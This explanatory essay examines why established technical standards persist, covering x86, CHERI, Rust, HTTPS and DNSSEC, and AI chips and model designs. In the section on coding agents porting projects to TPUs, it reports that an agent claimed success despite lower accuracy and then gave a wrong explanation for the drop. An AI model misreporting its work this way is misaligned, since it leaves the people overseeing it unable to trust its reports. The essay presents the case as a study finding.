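An x86 processor still starts in the 8086's 16-bit mode and switches to a modern mode moments later. In May 2023 Intel proposed x86S, a simplified version that would start directly in 64-bit mode. It would have removed the 16-bit modes and the ability to run 32-bit operating systems, but it would still have run 32-bit applications. Few users would have noticed, though firmware and some old operating systems would have needed changes or an emulator.

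Intel withdrew the plan in December 2024. Two months earlier, Intel and AMD had set up an advisory group to agree on the future of x86, with members including Microsoft, Google and Dell. By October 2025 the two companies had announced common additions, including a new way of handling interruptions to a program and a scheme called ChkTag for catching buffer overruns and uses of memory after a program has released it. The 432 was meant to stop the same kinds of error, but its capabilities limited what each program could access, whereas ChkTag only detects mistakes by comparing tags.

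AMD dropped some old features when it designed AMD64, so Intel's withdrawal of x86S does not prove that the owner of a standard can never remove anything from it. But AMD dropped them in a new mode that customers wanted because it could use more memory, whereas x86S would mainly have made chips easier to design.

### What the successful newcomers had

| Newcomer | How old software ran | Gain to the buyer | Who made the decision | Result |
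|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha with Windows | Translator | Almost none on old programs | Individual customers | Failed |
| Itanium | Very slowly at first | More memory, fast scientific work | Individual customers | Failed outside a niche |
| AMD64 | Directly, at full speed | More memory | Individual customers | Became the standard |
| Apple's Arm chips | Translator at about 78% of native speed | Speed and battery life | Apple | Succeeded |
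| Arm in phones | Little to preserve | Low power use | Phone makers | Became the standard |
| Arm in the cloud | Recompiled | Lower cost | Mostly cloud companies | Above 20% and growing |

Every challenger that succeeded offered buyers a gain they could see. That gain was not enough on its own, and the RISC chips of the early 1990s failed in the PC market despite offering one. Where customers had programs they could not give up, a challenger also needed a working way to run them. But a good converter could not rescue a machine that offered those customers nothing more, as FX!32 shows. In a new market such as phones, a challenger could do without a converter.

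Having a single owner also helped, because no one had to wait for others to switch first. Apple could move all its customers, and Google could change thousands of teams' software centrally. A single owner was not essential, since AMD64 spread one purchase at a time, and it was not enough for Itanium. Intel owned both Itanium and x86, but it did not own its customers' software and could not stop AMD from offering those customers an easier upgrade.

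Six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, especially because Apple had a converter, a large gain and control of the whole product together. The pattern fits the 432, which had no converter and no new market, and whose buyers would have lost speed. Its advantage was protection, which none of the successful newcomers used to win its market.

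## Have safer replacements displaced established standards elsewhere?

Buyers of AMD64 chips got some protection against malicious code, but they bought the chips for the extra memory. Safety was a main argument for the newcomer in four other cases: nuclear reactors, the CHERI processor technology, the Rust programming language and internet security protocols. These cases can show what helped or hindered these particular designs, but not how often safer designs win, because they are a small, hand-picked set.

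Safety complicates the switching inequality because part of the benefit often goes to people other than the buyer. For example, the owner of a hacked security camera may never notice that criminals are using it to attack a hospital. Suppose a safer camera costs 3 units more and is worth 1 unit more to its owner and 6 units more to everyone else. Even if it works with all the owner's existing equipment, so that switching loses no network benefit, the owner is 2 units worse off for buying it, while society as a whole, including the owner, is 4 units better off. A safer design can therefore fail without any lock-out because much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

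### Light-water reactors and their rivals

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split further atoms, and all need a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water (in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual form), graphite with a gas coolant, or liquid sodium with no moderator. In the 1950s engineers were pursuing all these designs. Today more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors.

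*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) explains this outcome with Arthur's model of competing technologies. The US Navy, under Hyman Rickover, chose light water reactors for its submarines and paid for their early development. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. By then Westinghouse and General Electric, which had learned the technology through naval work, had finished or started eight power reactors. In 1963 General Electric offered a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price, promising electricity 60% cheaper than the US Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 plants between 1962 and 1965. European governments took these orders as a sign that light water was best and began to abandon their own gas-cooled designs, which reassured the Americans.

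Each plant also made the next one cheaper. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. But many buyers relied on forecasts. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 megawatts.

There is good evidence that light-water reactors' early lead reinforced itself, but much weaker evidence that they were the worse design. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive, which nobody can observe. He shows, however, that heavy-water reactors had a better operating record than light-water ones up to 1987, although the comparison does not account for differences in regulation and the gap narrows when he averages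 by country. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors also did well from the mid-1980s, after a poor start.

However, the forecasts of the time did not clearly favor the rivals. A 1954 survey cited in Cowan's notes put the cost of electricity, in thousandths of a dollar per kilowatt-hour, at 6.4 and 6.8 for the two kinds of light-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder and 10.3 for a sodium-graphite design. The survey's author warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. Light water was a reasonable choice on those figures, and if it was a mistake, it was the second-degree kind, which people could recognize only later.

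The Navy tried one rival to the water-cooled reactor at sea, a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, says that it had superior characteristics but was less reliable. He still thinks light water won for reasons that had little to do with its merits for civilian power, and points to its inefficient use of fuel and its waste. But reliability is a merit, and the sodium-cooled reactor seems much like the 432, which was also better on paper and worse in service.

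Most of this argument concerns cost and reliability. The claim that other reactors would have been safer is harder to test. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) described ten advanced designs using information from their vendors, and its committee said it had not verified all of it. According to the vendors, a helium-cooled design and a sodium-cooled one would need no powered pumps to remove leftover heat after a shutdown. But Westinghouse and General Electric were by then offering light-water reactors that did the same, using gravity and natural circulation. A larger version of the Westinghouse design has run in China since 2018 and in the United States since 2023. Light-water reactors, the established design, thus gained much of their rivals' safety advantage, just as Intel adopted the RISC makers' methods in the Pentium Pro.

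Operating experience can hardly show which design is safest. American utilities wanted new light-water plants to suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation. A fleet with exactly that accident rate would have a 5% chance of running for 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. It would therefore take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage to give 95% confidence that a design met the target, and all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. Engineers have to rely instead on calculations and on tests of single features. China carried out one such test in 2023 at Shidao Bay, a commercial plant with two small helium-cooled reactors. Operators cut the power to the cooling systems, and the reactors cooled down by themselves. The test demonstrated the main safety feature of a rival to light-water reactors at a working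 power station, but one small plant provides little evidence of what a fleet would cost or how reliably it would run.

Accidents at existing plants have not opened the market to other designs either. Lindberg observes that neither governments nor utilities responded by pushing for other kinds of reactor, and he thinks a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would more likely end nuclear power altogether than bring in a replacement. Regulators also developed their rules alongside light-water reactors, so developers of other kinds have to meet requirements written for a different design. This raises c in the switching inequality, especially for the designs that differ most from light-water reactors.

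### CHERI brings capabilities back

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) revives the 432's idea of capabilities as a set of additions to existing instruction sets. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, a Californian research institute, began the work in 2010. Unlike Intel's engineers in 1975, they started from conventional processors with plenty of registers and wanted to keep existing C and C++ programs usable.

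In those languages, programs reach data through pointers, which on most chips are simply memory addresses. A 64-bit CHERI processor uses 128-bit pointers. Half of each pointer holds the address, and the rest holds permissions and a compressed form of the bounds, which are the lowest and highest addresses a program may reach through the pointer. For the 512-byte block at address 200,000 in the 432 example, the bounds are 200,000 and 200,511, so the processor stops a program that tries to read byte 600 of the block. The 432 had to look up the block's length in a table, but a CHERI processor already has the bounds in the same register as the address.

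To prevent forgery, the memory keeps a hidden tag, one extra bit for every 16 bytes, that programs cannot write to directly. If an ordinary instruction overwrites any part of a pointer, the hardware clears its tag, and programs can no longer use it as a pointer. A program can copy a pointer with narrower bounds or fewer permissions, but it cannot expand either. The tags take up less than 1% of memory. The larger pointers add more overhead because fewer of them fit in the processor's caches.

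Most programs need recompiling but few changes to their code. In 2021 the Cambridge group described a trial in which one engineer adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three months, changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). The engineer tested the result less thoroughly than a company would before selling it. Software that stores pointers as plain numbers, or that generates machine code as it runs, needs considerably more work. Old programs can also run without the full protection. TechInsights' *Codasip Protects Memory With Cheri* describes a processor from the European firm Codasip that switches to a coarser form of protection for code that hasn't been recompiled.

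CHERI's slowdown is far smaller than the 432's. Researchers have measured it mainly on Morello, an experimental processor that Arm built with British government support and began distributing in 2022. In the Cambridge group's first results, from 2023, fully protected programs ran about 15% slower on a standard set of tests. The group attributed much of the slowdown to compromises in the prototype and estimated that it would be about 2 to 3% on a mature chip. That estimate comes from the technology's own inventors, and nobody can confirm it until someone sells a fast CHERI processor.

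For years customers could not buy the technology. Haydn Povey, chief executive of the British company SCI Semiconductor, told Silicon Canals that the company was founded because the state had paid for Morello and other work but no commercial product had followed. Codasip had announced a commercial CHERI processor for the RISC-V instruction set (RISC-V International, 2023), but it licenses designs and leaves others to make the chips.

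The first commercial CHERI chips were only just arriving in 2026. SCI's chip, the ICENI, came back from the factory early that year, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). CHERIoT is an open-source version of CHERI for small devices that also stops programs from using memory they have already released. The ICENI runs at up to 250 MHz, which is enough for industrial equipment but not for a phone or a server. David Chisnall, who had objected that the pi test made the 432 look better than it was, is one of SCI's founders.

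CHERIoT (2025) announced in November 2025 that SCI planned to start mass production during 2026. By September, SCI had orders worth just over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, Tech.eu (2026) reported. The contracts were worth nearly four times as much as the orders, although Povey called demand "overwhelming". The British firm EnSilica is developing a second chip, using a design licensed from Codasip. EnSilica (2025) plans to sell it through ordinary distributors, and the British government is paying £5 million towards its development for critical infrastructure, according to the CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*. In April 2026, Codasip announced that it was selling its low-end processor business to concentrate on CHERI, Harold reports. That shows commitment, but a small company that relies on one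 technology also has more to lose if buyers stay away.

It is too early to say whether the market has accepted or rejected CHERI. CHERI appeared in 2010 and reached its first commercial chips sixteen years later. That is slow, but for most of that time there was nothing to buy, so low sales are not evidence of lock-out. RISC-V International is now standardizing a common base for CHERI, which should let compilers and operating systems support several makers' chips at once. The first buyers, makers of industrial and infrastructure equipment, also control most of their own software. The i960 did well with customers of that kind, and Arm first spread among phone makers, who also controlled most of their software.

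### Rust beside the old code in Android

Google addressed the same errors in software. Most of the lower layers of Android, its phone operating system, were written in C and C++, which leave programmers to keep track of memory. Rust is a newer language that gives programmers similar control. Its compiler works out which part of a program owns each piece of data, adds code to release the memory when the owner has finished with it, and rejects any program that might use the data afterwards. Rust programs also check array positions as they run. The 432's hardware dealt with dangling references and overruns while programs ran, whereas Rust's compiler catches many of the mistakes before the software ships.

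Around 2019 the Android team began to move new work into memory-safe languages. At first this meant mainly Java and Kotlin, and Rust followed for code close to the hardware. The team left most of the old code alone. Google (2024) explained why this could work so quickly. Programmers and attackers keep finding flaws in old code, and programmers fix them, so most of the remaining flaws are in code that somebody wrote or changed recently. If flaws survive for an average of λ years, then after t years the share of the original flaws still present is

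share remaining = e^(−t/λ)

With the average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years that Google used in its simulation, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or 13.5%, of its original flaws, which makes it about 7.4 times safer per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes that an independent study of open-source software found in 2022, it would be 3.4 times safer. In either case, rewriting the oldest code first would put most of the effort into the code that would improve least.

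| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2024 | 36 (estimate for the full year) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025), which puts the 2024 figure at fewer than 50. Google estimated 36 for 2024 by extrapolating from the 27 flaws in its bulletins up to September. Memory flaws fell by more than 80%, even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Their share fell partly because people found more flaws of other kinds. The percentages imply about 70 of these in 2019 and about 114 in 2024.

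The latest figures come from *Rust in Android* by Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android's security at Google. By then, Google's engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the platform, measured in net lines of code. They had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had much longer to search the older code. But even if four more flaws had gone unnoticed, the rate would be 1 per million lines, about a thousandth of the old one.

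Rust also helped the people who had to adopt it. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers but did not assign the languages at random, so teams may have picked Rust for tasks that suited it. Even a much smaller saving would matter for adoption, because engineers get it immediately, whereas the security benefit goes mostly to phone owners years later.

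The old and new code also had to work together. A Rust component in Android can call C++ code and be called by it, so k in the switching inequality is close to 1 and nobody has to wait for a complete rewrite. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve how the two languages work together, and developed its own conversion tools. Where Rust interacts with C++ or the hardware, programmers have to put the code in blocks marked "unsafe", which lifts some of the compiler's checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in these blocks.

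Android still has flaws despite its use of Rust. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports one critical error that let attackers run their own code on a phone without any action by the owner. The month's total of over 200 is higher than the roughly 150 flaws that Google's figures imply for all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components. Arghire doesn't separate memory errors from other flaws, so the fall in their share to below 20% in 2025 remains the latest good measure. Povey told Tech.eu that AI is finding hundreds of critical vulnerabilities. If AI tools uncover many old errors in C and C++, the share of memory flaws could rise for a while even as the code gets safer, because the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look.

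### Why HTTPS spread and DNSSEC did not

When a browser fetches a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone on the route can read or change it. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted connection. To set up the connection, the site sends a certificate from an organization that browsers trust, confirming that the site controls its domain name. The browser checks the certificate, and the two sides agree on a secret key. Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly for online payments, and most pages did not use it for the next twenty years.

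Google found that users of its Chrome browser loaded 30 to 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015, depending on the device, and 95 to 99% by about 2020.

DNSSEC protects an earlier step, in which the browser turns a site's name into a numerical address before contacting the site. The browser asks a resolver, usually run by the user's internet provider, which looks the name up in the domain name system (DNS). An attacker who slips in a false answer can send the user to the wrong machine. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name signs its records, and the organization running the domain above it (such as .com) vouches for the signing key, and so on up to the root of the system. A resolver can follow these signatures and reject a forged answer.

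Engineers settled the present form of DNSSEC in 2005. The root has been signed since 2010 and .com since 2011. Yet by the mid-2020s, owners had signed only about one in twenty .com names. APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, found that by then roughly a third of the world's users used resolvers that check the signatures.

| | HTTPS | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The site's owner; little since free certificates appeared in 2015 | The name's owner for signing, and the resolver's operator for checking |
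| Who benefits | Visitors, and owners who avoid browser warnings | Mostly visitors, who cannot see the difference |
| Partial adoption | Protects a site's visitors at once | Works only if the owner signs and the resolver checks |
| Gatekeepers | Browsers and Google's search engine pressed for it | Browsers did not; a few national registries paid for it |

Partial adoption provided much more protection with HTTPS than with DNSSEC. Every common browser already supported HTTPS, so a site that switched could protect all its visitors that day. DNSSEC protects a visitor only if the name's owner has signed it and the visitor's resolver checks signatures. If one name in twenty is signed, a third of users have resolvers that check, and the two are unrelated, DNSSEC covers about 1.7% of the combinations of user and name. Neither name owners nor resolver operators gain much until the other group adopts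 DNSSEC, which is how Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia arises.

Early adopters also risk being blamed for mistakes. In January 2012 NASA made an error with its DNSSEC keys, and customers of the internet provider Comcast, which had just begun checking DNSSEC signatures, could not reach nasa.gov. Some accused Comcast of blocking the site, because it still worked for people whose providers did not check signatures. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack tried to introduce DNSSEC, had problems and withdrew it, which left a small share of its users cut off for up to a day.

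At first, site owners who switched to HTTPS had to buy certificates and renew them by hand, and their pages could break if they carried advertisements from an unencrypted server. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and let software renew them. Browser makers meanwhile made plain HTTP less attractive. Google's search engine began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014. The main browsers offered the faster HTTP/2 protocol only over encrypted connections, and in 2016 Chrome stopped giving a user's location to unencrypted sites. From July 2018 Chrome labelled every plain HTTP page "Not secure".

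It is hard to tell how much browsers' pressure contributed to the move to HTTPS, because the move came within a few years of Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance. The most visible warning cannot have started the move, because Firefox users were already loading half their pages over HTTPS around the beginning of 2017. The warning more likely brought in site owners who had seen no reason to switch. Such owners are the hardest to persuade with a safety argument, because their visitors run the risk.

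No major browser put comparable pressure behind DNSSEC. Chrome experimented with it in 2011 but later dropped the feature. Browser makers also had less reason to support it once HTTPS had spread. An attacker who forges a DNS answer can send a user to the wrong machine, but that machine normally cannot produce a valid certificate for the site, so the browser shows a warning. HTTPS probably helped shut out DNSSEC because it already prevented most of the harm. Low adoption is therefore not by itself evidence that users are poorly protected.

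The exceptions suggest that money can replace pressure from browsers. The registries for the Dutch and Swedish national domains gave discounts to companies that signed their customers' names. More than half the names in each domain are signed, compared with one in twenty under .com, which uses the same protocol. These companies manage names in bulk, so one decision could cover hundreds of thousands of owners who had never heard of DNSSEC.

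Certificate authorities use DNS to check who controls a name, so an attacker who forges a DNS answer during that check might obtain a genuine certificate. Browser makers and certificate authorities agreed in 2025 that, from March 2026, the authorities must verify DNSSEC signatures wherever a name has them. Owners who sign their names therefore get some protection against false certificates, even if none of their visitors' resolvers check signatures.

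CHERI has no sponsor as powerful as the browsers were for HTTPS, or as Google was for Rust in its own operating system. But unlike with DNSSEC, one manufacturer can protect one device without waiting for anyone else. Nuclear power is the least favorable of the four cases in this respect, because a utility cannot try a new kind of reactor in part of an old one. The first buyer has to pay for a whole plant and risk it working badly.

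## How hard is it to leave today's AI chips and the transformer?

American utilities bought light-water reactors partly because the Navy had already paid to develop them. Computing researchers may favor some ideas for a similar reason. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. If the transformer won this way, better model designs may be failing today because nobody makes a chip that runs them well.

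Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, turned out to be very good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores. Unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks by about two decades but didn't shut them out permanently.

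Hooker concedes that the theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### Why transformers suit GPUs

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and each list has 4,096 numbers. A typical step multiplies all the lists by a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. That takes about 17 billion multiplications. A GPU can do many of them at once because no token's result in this step depends on another's. It can also use each weight it fetches from memory for all 1,000 tokens, which saves time because fetching a number usually takes much longer than multiplying it.

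The recurrent networks that language researchers used before 2017 had to finish one word before starting the next, so they left much of a GPU idle. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer that year said that one of its main advantages was faster, more parallel training. So they designed it partly for the hardware they had, much as IBM's engineers chose a processor that worked with cheap existing parts.

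Other designs fit today's AI chips much less well. Hooker describes capsule networks, an approach to image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. In 2020 Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Chip makers therefore design for models they expect people to use for years, and a researcher with an unusual idea has to use chips built for something else.

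### What CUDA provides

Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used for AI, and since 2007 it has supplied CUDA, a set of tools for programming them. CUDA lets programmers write kernels in a version of C++. Kernels are small programs that run on thousands of the chip's processing units at once. CUDA also includes a compiler, tools for finding errors, and libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for tasks such as multiplying matrices or passing data between chips.

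Most AI developers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a Python library that calls Nvidia's CUDA libraries. How hard it is to leave Nvidia therefore depends on how directly a team's own code uses Nvidia's software. AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offers three routes to its own software, ROCm. Programs that rely on a modern framework such as PyTorch should need no changes. Those that also use other CUDA libraries need small, local changes. Teams that wrote their own kernels have to convert them in stages with AMD's tools. AMD wants to sell its own chips, so this account is probably optimistic, but the order of difficulty is right.

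CUDA ties customers to a supplier in a different way than the 8086's instruction set did. Nvidia changes its GPUs' machine code between generations, and its driver can translate programs from an intermediate language into a particular chip's code. Google keeps the instruction set of its AI chips secret and reserves the right to change it. Customers' programs mostly depend on compilers and libraries, which a rival can imitate without copying the chip.

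AMD has struggled to do this well. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips. At the time, AMD's software was broken, and dozens of its engineers were working through the firm's bug reports. Six months later, SemiAnalysis gave AMD a meaningful chance. Customers who avoided AMD because its software did not work were rejecting a worse product, which isn't lock-out, even though CUDA's long head start helps explain why AMD's software was worse.

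Software habits also affect which ideas people try. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers and found signs of a "software lottery". One researcher told them that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Interviewees also reported large benefits from shared software, such as new students needing a few weeks to get started instead of six months. But Gururaja and colleagues also counted mentions of software frameworks in research papers and found that several had risen and then fallen. PyTorch itself replaced earlier favorites. Researchers have abandoned a dominant framework before, although each new leader has been more dominant than the last.

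### Leading labs already use several kinds of chip

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs one called Trainium. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Epoch AI also found that Google had more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

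Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and says this lets it match each job to the chip that suits it best. It calls Amazon its primary training partner, so it isn't using the rivals' chips simply as a reserve for Nvidia's. Anthropic's use of all three shows that a leading lab can build its models without depending on CUDA. It isn't evidence that labs prefer TPUs or Trainium, since they also spread their orders because no supplier can make enough chips.

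Switching AI chips is easier for a lab than leaving x86 was for a PC owner, because a lab writes most of its own software and spends so much on computing that a better price quickly pays for the engineering. If a lab spends $1 billion a year on chips and a rival's chips would save it 10%, it can spend up to $100 million on the move and recover it within a year. A university group that spends $10,000 would save only $1,000, which would not pay for a week of an engineer's time.

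The market is also growing so fast that the chips already installed matter little. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, at least 70% of the capacity in use at any time is less than a year old, since 1 − 1/3.3 is about 0.7. Buyers choose most of their hardware anew every year, so their software and skills are the main things tying them to one supplier.

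### Google pays for a converter

Google has offered a way to run PyTorch on TPUs since 2020, but TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that many teams still had to do a lot of extra engineering. In mid-2025 Google began building a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team, and the two companies made it open source in October 2026. Google, the newcomer to the market, is paying for most of the conversion, as in Choi's model of converters.

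*TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) says that moving a model should take little more than changing "cuda" to "tpu" in its code. The team tested about 4,900 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Of the most popular models, 98% ran without crashing. That is a modest standard, because a program can run and still give wrong answers. A stricter test checked the results of 839 language models when the length of the input varied, and 834 passed.

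Making a model run well on a TPU takes more work. A recent TPU multiplies matrices in units 256 numbers wide and 256 deep, so a model whose matrices are only 64 numbers wide would leave three-quarters of a unit's width unused. A GPU can use the spare capacity by running several small kernels at once, but a TPU has to run them one after another. TorchTPU's default way of passing data between chips can also make a job 30 to 40% slower, though programmers can often avoid this. Teams that need custom kernels must still write them specially for TPUs, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* (2026) notes.

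The software that runs finished models for users is also being adapted to chips other than GPUs. SGLang, one of the most widely used packages, runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Developers could already use it on TPUs through a separate version, and LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026) announced a joint project to make all its features available there.

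### AI agents can do much of the porting

Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, measured how much AI reduces the work of switching chips. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, move ten research projects from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU, mostly with Google's older PyTorch software. They drew the ten at random from projects that were small enough for one chip and looked feasible. For each, the agent ran the original program on a GPU, changed the code until it worked on a TPU, and compared the results.

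Eight of the ten migrations preserved the project's main result, or matched the GPU's result when the original program fell short of its published one. The median project took the agent just under two hours and cost $9.74 in model fees. People had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project. One project never ran to completion within the ten attempts allowed, and another produced a noticeably worse model.

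The failures are more worrying than the final score suggests. Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. In half of those 26, the program only ran inefficiently, for example because it kept recompiling its code, but in some of the others it calculated the wrong thing. In a separate test, the agent moved a language model to four TPU chips and reported success, although the model's accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%.

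One step in the wrong order probably caused the lower accuracy. During training, a program calculates how to adjust the model's weights and caps unusually large adjustments. The GPU version averaged the adjustments over 32 examples and then applied the cap. On the TPUs, each chip capped the average of its own eight examples before the program combined the four results. If the cap is 1 and the four chips calculate 4, 0, 0 and 0, averaging first gives 1, which the cap leaves unchanged. Capping first gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average only 0.25. An old software library caused the change in order, not the agent's code. When Sun and colleagues asked the agent to explain the lower accuracy, it attributed it to the TPU's lower numerical precision. That cannot be right, because a single TPU with the same precision had matched the GPU.

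Tests would catch many such errors, but only seven of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected included tests written by the project's own developers. Google had far better tests when it moved its server programs to Arm. The agent was more reliable when its instructions required it to compare its results with the GPU's. In the nine projects that finished, the researchers could confirm everything it claimed.

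Moving did not always save money. A finished training run cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much on the TPU as on the GPU, and four of the nine cost more. TorchTPU did better in the one case where Sun and colleagues tried it. Training took 1.98 hours instead of 3.68 and cost $2.37 instead of $3.14. Accuracy was 0.16 percentage points lower, but that difference is too small to mean much in a single run. At a saving of 77 cents a run, a team would need 13 runs to recover the median agent fee, and more to cover failed attempts and its own time. A company that trains similar models every day would recover the fee in two weeks.

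Custom kernels remain the hardest part. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) had models write AMD kernels to replace PyTorch operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, wrote code that compiled 75.5% of the time but was correct only 24.0% of the time. A much smaller model reached 34.0% after training on examples of such kernels. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. In *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend*, Zuhair reports that Claude Code converted one set of CUDA code for AMD's chips in half an hour. Zuhair thinks the method suits simple kernels better than complex ones.

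The largest buyers already use three chip suppliers, so they are not locked in at the chip level. Small teams with unusual kernels and few tests are still tied to CUDA, but TorchTPU and coding agents are making it easier for them to leave. PyTorch is a more firmly established standard than CUDA, and Nvidia's rivals have chosen to support it rather than replace it.

A choice of suppliers does not help every model design, though. GPUs, TPUs and Trainium are all built mainly for matrix multiplication, so a design that runs poorly on one will probably run poorly on the others.

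### Four ways to build a language model

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier text. It works in four steps:

1. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists and adding up the results. A high total means that the earlier token is relevant.
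3. It converts the totals into shares that add up to 1, with most going to the highest totals. This conversion is called softmax.
4. It adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its share.

The model can therefore look up any earlier token exactly, but it has to store every key and value. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, these take up about 128 KB per token. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 13 GB, nearly as much as the model's weights. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

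State-space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size. The simplest way to see how is to leave out the softmax in step 3. If q, k and v are the query, key and value, the output for token t is then

output = Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s = (Σ v_s k_sᵀ) q_t

where both sums run over every token s up to t. The part in brackets does not depend on the current query, so the model can keep it as a running total, S, and add to it as each token arrives. If each list has 128 numbers, S is a table of 128 × 128, or 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. Attention stores 256 numbers for every token, so it needs more memory from the 65th token on.

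Mamba is the best-known state-space model. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced it in December 2023, and the core of its second version, Mamba-2, amounts to

S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

The number a_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token, so the model learns what to forget. If a_t is 0.9 for ten tokens in a row, only 35% of the earlier contents remain, while a value of 1 keeps all of them. But new entries share the same table, so the entries in a long list of names and telephone numbers will eventually interfere with one another.

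A hybrid uses a state-space method, or something similar, in most of its layers and attention in the rest. The few attention layers provide exact lookup, while the other layers keep memory use low.

A normal language model produces one token at a time from left to right. The most common type of diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most confident predictions, and repeats until every blank is filled. It might write 100 tokens in 20 passes instead of 100.

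| Design | What it stores about earlier text | How it writes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Every key and value | One token at a time | Memory and work grow with length |
| State-space model | A summary of fixed size | One token at a time | Exact recall |
| Hybrid | Everything in a few layers, a summary in the others | One token at a time | Software must support both methods |
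| Diffusion model | Usually every key and value | Many tokens at once | Costs more to train |

Yazdanbakhsh (2025) of Google DeepMind worries in *Beyond Moore's Law* that chips designed for transformers could hold back diffusion models for text. Diffusion is a poor example, because most diffusion language models contain a transformer and use GPUs well by processing many tokens in each pass. The computation needed for training is a better explanation for their slow spread. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie and colleagues (2024) found that such a model needed about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary language model to predict text equally well.

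### What happens in a fair comparison?

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) is one of the best comparisons of Mamba models with transformers. The team, mostly from Nvidia, trained models of about 8 billion weights on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba-2 model equalled or beat the transformer on many tests, but did worse when it had to copy from its input, for example to look up a number in a phone book. A hybrid with only four attention layers out of 56 beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. The team predicted that the hybrid could generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

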